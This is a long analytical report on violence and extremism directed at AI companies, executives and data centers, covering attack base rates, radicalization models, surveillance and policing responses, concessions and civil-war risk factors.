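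The rate also depends on who counts as having the grievance. Data Center Watch found 843 local opposition groups. Nobody knows whether Gibson's attacker belonged to one, but if so, and if each group had 100 active members, the rate among those members would be about one in 84,000.

Half of all adults are worried about AI, so even if every attacker were among them, a worried adult would be only twice as likely to attack as the average adult.

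### Comparison with other causes

CSIS recorded 152 right-wing and 41 left-wing attacks and plots in the United States between 2016 and July 2025, according to the Catholic news site Zeale. That is about 16 right-wing and four left-wing incidents a year, so two attacks over AI would equal half of a typical year's left-wing total. Roughly 100 million American adults call themselves conservative and 65 million liberal, which works out to about one right-wing incident a year for every 6 million conservatives and one left-wing incident for every 15 million liberals. By this crude measure, people worried about AI are much less violent than either group, though the CSIS figures include foiled plots and the count of two AI attacks does not.

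The CSIS figures are disputed. They attracted wide attention because they showed more left-wing than right-wing incidents in the first half of 2025 (LAist, 2025). Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, replied that the analysis had "fatal analytic flaws" and risked feeding false narratives about political violence. CSIS has since refined its coding rules and warns in its *U.S. Terrorism Incidents Dataset* (2026) that the current data may not match its earlier figures.

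ISD identified 92 people involved in 74 attacks and plots in 2025. It linked 16 incidents to nihilistic online subcultures, six to militant Islamism and three to white supremacy, and had no category for AI. Only 12 of the 92 people had ties to a specific group. People who attack over AI without belonging to an organization are therefore typical of recent American attackers, and their lack of ties to a group does not by itself suggest a new kind of extremist.

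A rare kind of violence can become much more common within a few years. The research group PERIL tracks plots and attacks, many of them at schools, by people who embrace violence for its own sake. Its *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) counts eight worldwide in 2023, 24 in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 69 by mid-November 2026. But the same count rose from one in 2016 to 16 in 2018, then halved in 2019. If attacks over AI averaged two a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven, so a doubling to four in 2027 would be weak evidence of a trend.

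### How a cause becomes a terrorist cause

McCabe considers violence over AI alongside the history of how terrorist causes emerge. American violence over abortion is a useful comparison because it also grew at the edge of a large lawful movement. The Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in 1973. Arson and bombings at clinics began later that decade, but nobody murdered an abortion doctor until Michael Griffin shot David Gunn in Florida in 1993. Paul Hill, a former minister, publicly defended the killing as justifiable homicide, and in July 1994 he shot dead another doctor and the doctor's escort.

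By then a small circle of activists had a moral argument for killing, an example to follow and people who would praise the next killer. Opponents of AI have the beginnings of the first two. The argument that force is justified to prevent extinction is easy to find, and there have been attacks that others could copy. But the organized groups reject that argument, and there is no known network to support people who act on it. The abortion case suggests that such a network can take many years to form, so a few years without violence would not mean that one won't emerge.

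### From opinion to action

In *The Staircase to Terrorism* (2005), the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam tries to explain why so few aggrieved people become terrorists. He imagines a staircase that narrows as it rises from the ground floor of a building to the fifth. Everyone who feels unfairly treated starts on the ground floor. On the first floor, people look for ways to improve their situation, and most stop there if they think decisions are made fairly. On the second, those who go on direct their anger at an enemy, and on the third they adopt a morality that permits violence. On the fourth, they join a terrorist organization and come to see the world divided into "us" and "them". On the fifth, they overcome their inhibitions against killing.

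If Moghaddam is right, fair hearings should keep most people on the lower floors, and attackers should pass through each floor in turn. Lygre and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in 2011 and found evidence for most of the psychological processes in the model, but not for the steps from one floor to the next. The upper floors also fit the Altman case badly, because the suspect allegedly acted without an organization, and the groups he had contacted told him not to be violent.

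Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, also psychologists, reject the single staircase. In their two-pyramids model of 2017, one pyramid ranks people by opinion. Most people are at the bottom and do not care about the cause. Above them are people who sympathize with it, then people who think violence is justified, and finally a few who feel a personal duty to act. The other pyramid ranks people by what they do, from nothing through lawful activism and illegal acts to terrorism. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not require a high place in the other. Someone might join an attack out of loyalty to a friend, or for excitement or status, and learn the ideology later.

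This model predicts that changing people's opinions may do little to prevent attacks. It fits the large gap between the millions who tell pollsters that violence can be justified and the very few who commit any, but almost any other theory would fit it too. The model describes that gap better than it explains which people become violent. In a 2021 review, Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues found that radicalization was generally only weakly linked to age, income and similar characteristics, but more strongly linked to traits that also predict ordinary crime, such as low self-control and thrill-seeking.

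McCauley and Moskalenko have also suggested that lone attackers tend to be of two kinds. Some are isolated people with a grievance, a mental disorder and experience with weapons. Others feel the suffering of strangers intensely and believe they must do something about it. They based this on a few cases, and the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. Prosecutors attribute to Altman's attacker a document that includes a promise to "lead by example", which resembles the second kind. His lawyers describe a psychotic crisis, which is closer to the first.

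### Veilleux-Lepage's theory

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada wrote the April 2026 West Point study on AI and political violence. He asked how AI might change society in ways that produce more terrorists, whereas most terrorism researchers had asked how terrorists might use AI. According to the Miami Herald, he told Newsweek that opposition to AI is "better understood as a grievance structure than a movement", meaning that people with nothing else in common can have the same complaint.

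He begins with three domains of grievance:

- **The economic order.** Some workers and towns bear the costs of AI, while a small number of companies and investors collect most of the gains.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments fail to regulate AI, or use it themselves for surveillance, policing and war. He also puts fear of extinction here, because it depends on the belief that institutions will not act in time.
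- **Social and personal life.** AI weakens communities and people's sense of identity, and sometimes injures a particular person, as when a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions.

In all three, he argues, AI creates an accountability gap, meaning that it causes serious harm for which no identifiable person seems responsible. Suppose a program rejects a woman's claim for disability benefits. Its designers made their choices months earlier and have never heard of her. The official who sends the rejection letter did not make the decision, and the agency may be unable to explain it.

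She could appeal, but Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI is changing faster than courts, regulators and training programs can respond. He calls this the "tempo problem". If people conclude that legal channels are closed, a few may look for others. They then direct their anger at whatever makes AI visible, such as an executive, a laboratory or a data center.

The last step is target substitution. As executives hire bodyguards and companies fortify their offices, he expects attackers to turn to electrical substations, local officials and researchers on open campuses. Local officials usually have no security, and their home addresses are public.

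Veilleux-Lepage expects this violence to spread beyond the anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists whom Lubrano studies. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* explains that this would make attackers harder to find, because many counterterrorism systems look for known organizations, flows of money or a clear ideology. An angry resident or a worker who has lost a job may have none of these.

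### How well the theory fits

Veilleux-Lepage offers the theory as a framework and has not tested it against data. He drew it from cases in North America and western Europe, and thinks grievances may develop differently in China, India or the Gulf states. He also recognizes that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, and that there would be far more violence if those grievances were enough to cause it. He considers them necessary but not sufficient, and relies on Moghaddam and on McCauley and Moskalenko to explain why a few people act. The theory can therefore help researchers decide where to look for attackers, but they can't use it to predict how many there will be.

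The accountability gap is the most original part of the theory and the hardest to test. Researchers have often found that people mobilize more readily when they can name someone to blame, so a harm with nobody to blame should lead to resignation at least as often as to violence. Veilleux-Lepage expects some people to find a substitute to blame. This is plausible, but both calm and violence would then fit the theory unless he can specify when each will happen.

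The two clearest American cases do not depend on an accountability gap. Gibson had publicly supported the data center, and Altman runs one of the companies building the most advanced AI. Their attackers may have been wrong about how much either man could change, but they did not have to look for a stand-in. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot could also pursue the company she held responsible. She sued Character.AI, which agreed to settle in January 2026. A lawsuit can narrow an accountability gap by forcing a company to answer for its product.

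In Saline Township, Michigan, the board rejected a data center, then gave in after a lawsuit. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in May 2026 because of death threats. "I can't take it anymore," she said, according to the Miami Herald. Some residents apparently blamed the people who had first tried to stop the project because they could reach those people but not the developer.

### Do attackers move to easier targets?

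Terrorists have sometimes responded to tighter security by changing targets. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Stronger defenses at American embassies were followed by more assassinations of officials outside them. But such displacement is far from automatic. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures against ordinary crime and found signs of displacement in about a quarter of their observations. About as often, crime also fell in nearby places that had no extra protection.

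Organized groups are the most likely to change targets, because they have many to choose from and can study which are guarded. A person angry about one data center may care about only one council vote. No public information about the Indianapolis shooting suggests that the attacker first considered an executive. The shooting took place four days before the attack on Altman, so security added after that attack cannot explain the choice of target. Companies had already increased protection for executives after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but Altman's attacker allegedly still went to his home.

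Officials are also common targets in disputes unrelated to AI. Among the 2025 attackers and plotters who wanted to harm a particular group or person, 21 percent chose public officials or other public figures, according to ISD. More threats against council members could therefore reflect a general rise in hostility to politicians. To show that attackers are switching from executives to officials, researchers would need to find that threats to officials rose most where executives had become harder to reach.

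AI researchers have so far faced much less violence than the theory might suggest. The best precedent for attacks on them is the campaign against scientists who experiment on animals. In 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up his primate research after activists repeatedly harassed his family. Activists had also left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues at the wrong house. Animal researchers were easier to replace as targets than the industries they served, but they were also doing the exact work the activists wanted to stop.

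The most accessible target may be a machine. A driverless taxi stands unguarded in the street, and a protester can stop it without hurting anyone. The Soufan Center notes that activists in San Francisco have disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and that others have damaged the cars. People who do this may never consider violence against a person, so the number of vandalized taxis is a poor predictor of attacks on executives.

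### The Thompson killing as a model

Thompson's killing in December 2024 gave people with a grievance against a company a widely known example, though it had nothing to do with AI. Police found ammunition at the scene marked with the words "delay", "deny" and "depose", a reference to insurers' tactics. Writings attributed to Luigi Mangione, the man charged with the murder, blame the health insurance industry for harming people on a large scale. Admirers raised money for his defense and sold merchandise with his picture. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) advises considering resistance to AI together with anti-corporate feeling among younger people.

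The killing seems to have influenced how later attackers presented themselves. Investigators also found messages on ammunition after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and after a shooting at an immigration office in Dallas two weeks later. Neither target was a business executive, so if these attackers were imitating the Thompson killing, they copied its way of sending a message rather than its cause. The Altman attack resembles the Thompson killing more closely, since the suspect allegedly went after a chief executive and carried a written justification. But Kaczynski also attacked businessmen and explained himself in writing, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the suspect copied the Thompson killing.

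If each attack inspires R imitations on average, and R is below 1, one original attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) attacks in total, counting the original. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that R was about 0.3 for American mass killings with firearms, with the effect lasting about two weeks. At that rate, 100 original attacks would become about 143. If R were 0.8, they would become 500, and at 1 or above, attacks would keep generating new ones. Other researchers have found that the timing of mass killings is consistent with chance, so even 0.3 may be too high.

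Nobody has estimated R for attacks over AI, and there are too few cases to try. The April attacks came close together, but Altman's alleged attacker had written in December that it was "time to actually act", so the Indianapolis shooting could at most have affected his timing. PERIL's figures may reflect stronger imitation, because the attackers it tracks belong to online communities that revere earlier killers. Kaczynski has admirers of this kind, but people who have attacked over AI do not yet appear to have a comparable following.

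### The June plot and mixed motives

The plot that would add most to a count of violence over AI is one of the hardest to classify. Prosecutors charged five people with conspiracy to commit murder over an alleged plan to attack a mixed martial arts event on the White House lawn on 14 June 2026. The investigation began four days before the event, when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect told police he had been stockpiling weapons. The Secret Service said the event was never at risk, but that some suspects were still at large.

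According to prosecutors, the young man had joined an online group whose complaints included data centers using up local water supplies, corrupt officials and the Jeffrey Epstein files. The Miami Herald reports that the group also objected to American support for Israel. Without AI, the group would still have had most of these complaints, and the White House would have been just as obvious a target. The case is therefore better evidence that people angry at the powerful now count data centers among their grievances than that opponents of AI are forming armed groups.

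Attacks with mixed motives, in which AI is a minor complaint, could increase faster than attacks over AI itself. A complaint about water might lead someone to join an online group where others introduce him to violence, even if he would never have attacked a data center. Most of the group's members may care little about AI.

### Insiders

Veilleux-Lepage also warns about two kinds of insiders: workers whom automation has displaced or devalued, and AI researchers who come to believe that their own work is wrong. Both know their workplaces better than an outsider would. No attack by a displaced or devalued worker has yet been clearly about AI. In April 2026 a fire destroyed a warehouse in California, and the worker accused of starting it had a grievance over pay. A similar worker might instead blame a robot or a scheduling program.

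No AI researcher is known to have attacked a colleague, an executive or a laboratory because of fears about AI. Researchers who object can instead attract attention by resigning, as Jacob Coxon and David Robinson did, whereas a warehouse worker who quits in protest is unlikely to make the news. People with the researchers' skills can also usually find another job.

Scientists are still capable of such attacks. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army researcher, mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence was not conclusive on its own. No AI researcher has been violent so far, but this offers limited reassurance because so few people do this work. If 20,000 people worked at the leading AI companies, and each were 100 times as likely to attack as a member of the worried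 public, there would still be only about one attack every 34 years.

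## How governments and companies respond

Few people carry out attacks over AI, and many of those who do belong to no group that police could watch. American intelligence agencies and at least one AI company have responded by monitoring opponents of AI more broadly, hoping to spot an attacker early. As a result, they also observe many people who have done nothing illegal.

### American police and intelligence agencies

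Much of what the public knows about this monitoring comes from leaked documents. In May 2026, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. New York police analysts warned that within five years AI could lead to large protests, civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Neither the FBI nor Homeland Security uses that category in its public reports on domestic extremism.

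The documents cover very different kinds of behavior. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried...* (2026) reports that the New York analysts discussed the Zizians, while several fusion centers followed town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. A Virginia bulletin warned that anti-government extremists might scout technology sites. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that critics object to agencies listing photography and attendance at demonstrations as suspicious.

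In December 2025, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other agencies that extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers, though its analysts had no specific information about local plans. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes the alert, which The Intercept obtained. The analysts cited a post about wanting to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk, although the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly.

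The *Dune* references are a weak warning sign, because the novels have millions of readers and many people who dislike AI make the same joke. The references look less absurd in hindsight, since the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home four months later had taken his online name from the books. His message calling for action was a better warning sign, though still ambiguous.

### The counterterrorism strategy and claims of foreign influence

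The White House published a new counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026. It prioritizes drug cartels and gangs, Islamist terrorists, and "violent left-wing extremists, including anarchists and anti-fascists", according to *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026). The Washington Times reported that the government promises to "map" the left-wing groups "at home" and "identify their membership". In the strategy, the government also pledges not to use counterterrorism powers against Americans "who simply disagree with us".

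The priorities of the new US counter-terrorism strategy would cover anarchists who burn power cables and data center sites, but not eco-fascists. *The New US Counter-Terrorism Strategy* (Holmer, 2026) criticizes the omission of far-right extremism. The priorities are also a poor guide to people like the suspect in the Altman case, who has no known ties to anarchists or anti-fascists.

Some Republicans treat opposition to data centers as a product of Chinese influence. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate, pointing to left-wing nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. House Republicans asked the FBI for a briefing. Collins (2026) replies in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55 percent of the opposition. Foreign money could help spread a campaign,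 but it would not explain why residents worry about their own wells and electricity bills.

On 14 September, President Trump wrote of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". Two days later, the Justice Department warned that people who promote a foreign power's goals, including at demonstrations, may have to notify the government. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) infers from the timing that the department had opponents of AI in mind, but the notice names no protests.

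### Europe

The 2025 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, lists 58 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2024 that national authorities classified as terrorism. Left-wing extremists and anarchists accounted for 21 of these attacks but only 28 of the 449 terrorism arrests. Their share of arrests is lower partly because police arrest many suspected jihadists for planning, financing or propaganda before any attack. The low share is also consistent with the difficulty German police have had in catching the Vulkangruppe.

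EU law treats property damage as terrorism only if the damage is extensive and likely to endanger lives or cause major economic loss, and the attackers intend to intimidate the public, coerce a government or destabilize a country. Europol's terrorism figures therefore leave out many small fires. Countries also apply the rules differently, and Italy reports most of the left-wing and anarchist attacks.

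European governments can still respond harshly to disruptive protest. In 2023 the French government dissolved Les Soulèvements de la Terre ("Earth Uprisings"), an environmental network, after protesters fought police at a reservoir site in Sainte-Soline. France's highest administrative court overturned the decision that November. It agreed that the network had encouraged property damage but ruled that dissolving it was disproportionate.

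### Company security

Technology companies were protecting their executives long before the attacks over AI. Facebook, now Meta, spent about $20 million on security for Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 and about $27 million in 2024. Large data centers have fences, cameras and guards, but the power lines outside and the homes of ordinary employees are harder to protect. When police were looking for Sam Kirchner in November 2025, OpenAI advised staff to hide their badges when they left the office.

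Some groups want the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), supporters say this would give AI companies federal help against cyberattacks that could spread to other industries. But *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites sources who say the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics, because companies and federal police could share more information about them. ARI, one of the groups behind the proposal, also campaigns for AI regulation, so the idea does not come only from companies that want to avoid scrutiny. Britain classified data centers as critical infrastructure in 2024, mainly to help them withstand cyberattacks and outages.

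The most detailed reporting on a company's monitoring concerns Anthropic. In another article for The American Prospect, Boguslaw draws on a job advertisement and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. The advertisement, for an intelligence specialist, listed "activism" among the global threats to investigate, alongside terrorism and crime. One of the managers, Keon Ellison, described a day when organizers moved a protest forward while an executive was visiting the city. Samdesk, a firm that tracks risks for Anthropic, gave the security team about an hour's warning, and the team took the executive to a hotel by another route. Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic interfered with the protest.

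Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process", and said this helped it notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents the company reported to police. This suggests the process identifies some of the right people, though it does not show how many of those tracked never do anything.

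Anthropic reported a man to police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its policy, so critics could accuse it of reporting him too readily and of withholding the evidence. A critic quoted by Common Dreams expects companies to "over-disclose" as they become more hated. Companies also face criticism if they stay silent. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months after OpenAI had banned the shooter's account for violent content without telling police.

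### Is broad monitoring worth the cost?

Officials can point to gunfire at a councilman's home, a firebomb at Altman's gate and the Berlin power cuts. An agency may face an inquiry if it overlooks the next attacker, but it is not usually penalized for writing an unnecessary report. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. Some of the material is in public posts, which police can normally read without a warrant.

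Civil liberties lawyers reply that these methods treat lawful opposition as a warning sign. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told Computing that reports of suspicious activity often describe vague or innocent behavior and leave officers room to see what they expect. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that the local alert associated "legitimate, popular political concerns" with terrorism. In an earlier case, Pennsylvania's governor apologized in 2010 because the state had paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

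Relatives and acquaintances have provided some of the most useful warnings. Theodore Kaczynski's brother recognized his writing, a mother alerted police before the alleged plot against the White House event, and a campaigner warned AI companies about Kirchner. People in a movement may be less willing to give such warnings if they think police regard them all as suspects. Police run much less of this risk when their monitoring starts with a specific threat than when they monitor a town hall, and they have fewer harmless people to investigate.

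### When repression deters and when it backfires

Researchers who study protest use "repression" to mean action that makes dissent harder or more dangerous, from surveillance and arrests to shootings. It can deter people who fear punishment, and arrests can remove the people who organize attacks. It can also cause a backlash by angering bystanders and persuading moderates that peaceful methods are useless. Troops and trials broke up the Luddites, which shows that deterrence can work, at least against isolated groups.

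Evidence from other conflicts is mixed on whether crackdowns reduce violence. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a 1972 operation in which the army retook districts held by paramilitaries, was followed by a clear fall in attacks. Overall, they found more evidence that the measures provoked violence than that they deterred it. But Jason Lyall found that Chechen villages shelled by Russian forces later saw 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks than similar villages that were not shelled. Even indiscriminate violence can suppress an insurgency for a time, though it does terrible harm to civilians.

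Violence over abortion in the United States is a closer parallel to violence over AI. William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich studied state laws that gave abortion clinics special protection and found no evidence that the laws deterred attacks or provoked more of them. Most of what the laws prohibited was already illegal, so they may have changed little for people willing to commit arson or murder.

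The effect of repression seems to depend partly on whether the state leaves a peaceful alternative open. Mark Lichbach argued in 1987 that dissidents switch between peaceful and violent methods depending on which the government represses. In 1998 Will Moore found this pattern in Peru and Sri Lanka. A government that punishes arson but tolerates demonstrations gives people a reason to demonstrate instead. If it punishes both, an angry person has less to lose by choosing arson.

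Dieter Rucht's *Campaigns, Skirmishes and Battles* (1990) compares the anti-nuclear movements in the United States, France and West Germany. American opponents could challenge reactors at licensing hearings and in court, and even their illegal protests were mostly peaceful. In May 1977, police arrested 1,414 people who had occupied the Seabrook site in New Hampshire, without a serious fight. West German opponents sometimes won in court but also fought large battles with police. French opponents had less influence, because the central government and the state electricity company controlled the nuclear program.

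On 31 July 1977, tens of thousands of people marched toward Creys-Malville, in southeastern France, where a consortium led by the state electricity company was building a fast breeder reactor. The authorities had banned the demonstration and sent about 5,000 police. Police grenades killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher, and maimed other protesters. The movement quarreled over violence, and large protests at the site mostly ended. But a few opponents became more extreme. In January 1982, the Swiss activist Chaïm Nissim fired rockets at the unfinished reactor, injuring nobody.

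Police action had a different result at Wyhl, in West Germany. In February 1975, police used water cannons to clear opponents from the site of a planned reactor. Many were local farmers and winegrowers, who were hard to dismiss as radicals. Within days about 28,000 people came to the site and many reoccupied it, and the utility never built the reactor. A crackdown on farmers who object to a data center could also win them sympathy, but arresting one person for a firebombing probably would not.

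### Facial recognition in China

Surveillance can suppress unrest without a visible crackdown for people to rally against. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps China's local governments do this. They combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of government purchases. The unrest was not specifically about AI.

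Police in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the administrative area around a city, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 incidents in a quarter), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 additional contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture. Estimates that used weather to isolate the effect of unrest were larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

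The effect of these purchases on later unrest is harder to measure, because police buy the most technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at days when unrest was taking place elsewhere in China. On such days, local conditions such as thunder and rain influenced whether people also protested in a particular prefecture. The study tested whether weather that usually favors unrest had less effect where police already had more facial recognition. In the simplest version of the estimate:

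effect of favorable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

The effect of favorable weather is 0.92 where police had already bought an average amount of facial recognition, and it falls by a quarter, to 0.69, where they had bought one standard deviation more. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments. Surveillance cameras had no clear effect alone but strengthened the effect of facial recognition. But police purchases were not random, so other measures police took at the same time could explain part of the result.

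The companies also gained, producing about 49 percent more software two years after winning their first such contract than before it. In a country where people were protesting against AI surveillance, this response would expand the surveillance and make it harder to organize against. Facial recognition is probably less useful against a lone attacker, who does not need a crowd and can wear a mask. The study measured incidents rather than grievances, so people may have stayed at home without becoming less angry.

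### What concessions can do

Governments and companies can also remove some of the reasons for anger. They could compensate people who live near data centers, make operators pay for new power lines, regulate dangerous AI systems or support workers who lose their jobs. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. Nobody has tested whether such promises prevent attacks over AI, so the evidence comes from other disputes.

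Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth studied Israeli actions toward Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Terrorist attacks generally fell after conciliatory actions and stayed the same or rose slightly after repressive ones. The results varied by period, and Israel may have been more willing to make concessions when it already expected calm.

Income support is among the responses with the best evidence, although unemployment insurance in Brazil reduced ordinary crime rather than political violence. In the Philippines, Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston studied an experiment in which randomly chosen villages were the first to receive cash payments for poor families. Those villages had fewer conflict incidents. But they also found that an earlier program of local building projects increased violence, apparently because insurgents tried to sabotage it.

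Studies of an Indian program that guarantees rural employment also disagree. Thiemo Fetzer found that it stopped poor harvests from leading to more conflict. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence rose soon after the program began, perhaps because villagers started to help the police and insurgents retaliated. These results come from poor areas with active insurgencies. The closest evidence from richer countries is indirect. Spending cuts in Europe were often followed by unrest, so protecting benefits might prevent some unrest.

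Compensation can also reduce support for a project. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss area whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. About 51 percent said yes, but only 25 percent did when offered yearly payments. Some seem to have regarded acceptance as a civic duty until the money made it look like taking a bribe. Residents are less likely to see accepting a private data center as a civic duty, which may be why polls find that tax cuts make data centers more popular. The Swiss survey asked only about acceptance, so it doesn't show whether payments affect the risk of violence.

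There is even less evidence about safety regulation. Such regulation could give people who fear extinction a reason to believe that lawful campaigning works, but only if they think the rules will be enforced. Weak rules presented as a solution could convince some of them that campaigning does not work.

Concessions risk encouraging more attacks, because people may copy an attack that appears to win something. Farmers who raised wages during the Swing riots gave laborers elsewhere a reason to riot. Officials can limit this risk by bargaining with the people who attend hearings and keeping to the same timetable whether or not someone attacks. Concessions will not satisfy a person who wants to abolish AI, but they may make that person easier to catch, since neighbors who think the county treated them fairly have less reason to protect an arsonist.

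## Could a dispute over AI become a civil war?

A civil war over AI alone is very unlikely in a rich democracy. Opponents of AI have no army or territory, and they can often win votes. AI could more plausibly worsen an existing conflict, or help a small group seize power, leading others to resist by force. Researchers have identified several conditions that make civil war more likely, and most have little to do with how angry people are.

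### Weak states

*Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) covers 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. It counts a conflict between a state and an organized group as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people in total, averaged at least 100 deaths a year, and killed at least 100 people on each side. More than 120 conflicts qualified. Apart from wars against colonial rule, only two of them began in the West.

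Fearon and Laitin found that poverty was one of the strongest predictors of civil war. When average income was $1,000 lower, in 1985 dollars, the odds of a civil war starting in a given year were 41 percent higher. They estimate that an otherwise typical country had an 18 percent chance of civil war over a decade if its income was $573 a person, 11 percent at $1,995 and 1 percent at $9,505. They describe the richest fifth of countries as "practically immune".

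Large populations, mountains, oil exports and recent political upheaval also raised the risk of civil war. Ethnic diversity did not raise it among countries with similar incomes, and democracies were no safer than other countries. Income inequality showed no clear effect, though the data were poor.

"Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War", a 2003 paper by James Fearon and David Laitin, argues that low income raises the risk of civil war mainly because poor governments have weak police forces and armies, and because rebels can find recruits more easily. If they are right, an AI boom would not protect a country whose government could not tax the profits, since average income could rise while the government struggled to pay its police. Their theory also describes small rural bands that hide from a stronger army. Some data centers are in remote countryside, but most Americans and Europeans live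 in towns and suburbs, where guerrillas would find it hard to hide.

### Excluded groups

Other researchers think studies like this one dismissed grievances too quickly, because they measured inequality between individuals rather than between groups. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. It covered about 450 groups a year from 1991 to 2005, during which 52 conflicts began.

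Groups excluded from national power had about three times the odds of entering a conflict. Groups much richer or poorer than the rest of the country also fought more often. Cederman and colleagues measured this gap as:

inequality = [ln(g/G)]²

Here g is the group's output per person and G is the country's average. The result is zero for a group at the average and rises as the group's output moves further from the average in either direction. In the main estimate, which leaves out groups of fewer than 500,000 people, a group with half or twice the average output per person had about 2.3 times the odds of conflict of a group at the average. A group with a third or three times the average had about eight times the odds. In Yugoslavia, for example, the prosperous Slovenes broke away in 1991, and the much poorer Albanians of Kosovo rebelled later in the decade. The estimates are rough because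 there were few conflicts and local economic data are unreliable in some countries.

AI could deepen an older grievance, even though opponents of AI are not an ethnic group with a homeland. This could happen if a government used AI to police an excluded minority, or built data centers that drained the minority's water. AI could also make one region so much richer that its people resented sharing the money.

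### Factional politics

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) compared 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with 351 cases in which a country in the same region stayed stable. The outbreaks included civil wars and sudden collapses of democracy. Its model used conditions two years earlier and correctly classified about 80 percent of both the civil wars and the stable cases.

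The most dangerous condition was a partial democracy with factionalism. These countries hold competitive elections, but the elections are not fully fair or political participation is not fully open. Their rival blocs also refuse to compromise. Their odds of civil war were 28.5 times those of a full autocracy, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 118. Full democracies were not significantly more at risk than full autocracies. High infant mortality, state discrimination against a minority and armed conflict in at least four neighboring countries also raised the risk.

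One critic objected that the ratings of factionalism partly reflect violence that has already begun. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, the result barely changed. However, *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reports that the model has predicted less well in recent years.

In 2010 every rich Western country counted as a full democracy in ratings from the Polity project. Polity put the United States below its threshold for democracy at the end of 2020, moved it back above the next year, and lowered its rating again in 2025. Other researchers may disagree with that rating, and the United States still has low infant mortality and peaceful neighbors, both of which are associated with a lower risk of civil war. If the country is becoming a partial democracy divided into factions, AI would be a minor reason. But a dispute over AI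 would become more dangerous if each faction saw it as another fight it had to win.

### Surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who looks for long-term patterns in history, attributes many revolutions to "elite overproduction", in which far more people expect elite positions than a society can provide. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites" and organize a discontented public against the government. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin expects AI to create many more counter-elites by taking work from graduates. He worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and four by 2010, and many new lawyers earn far less than they hoped.

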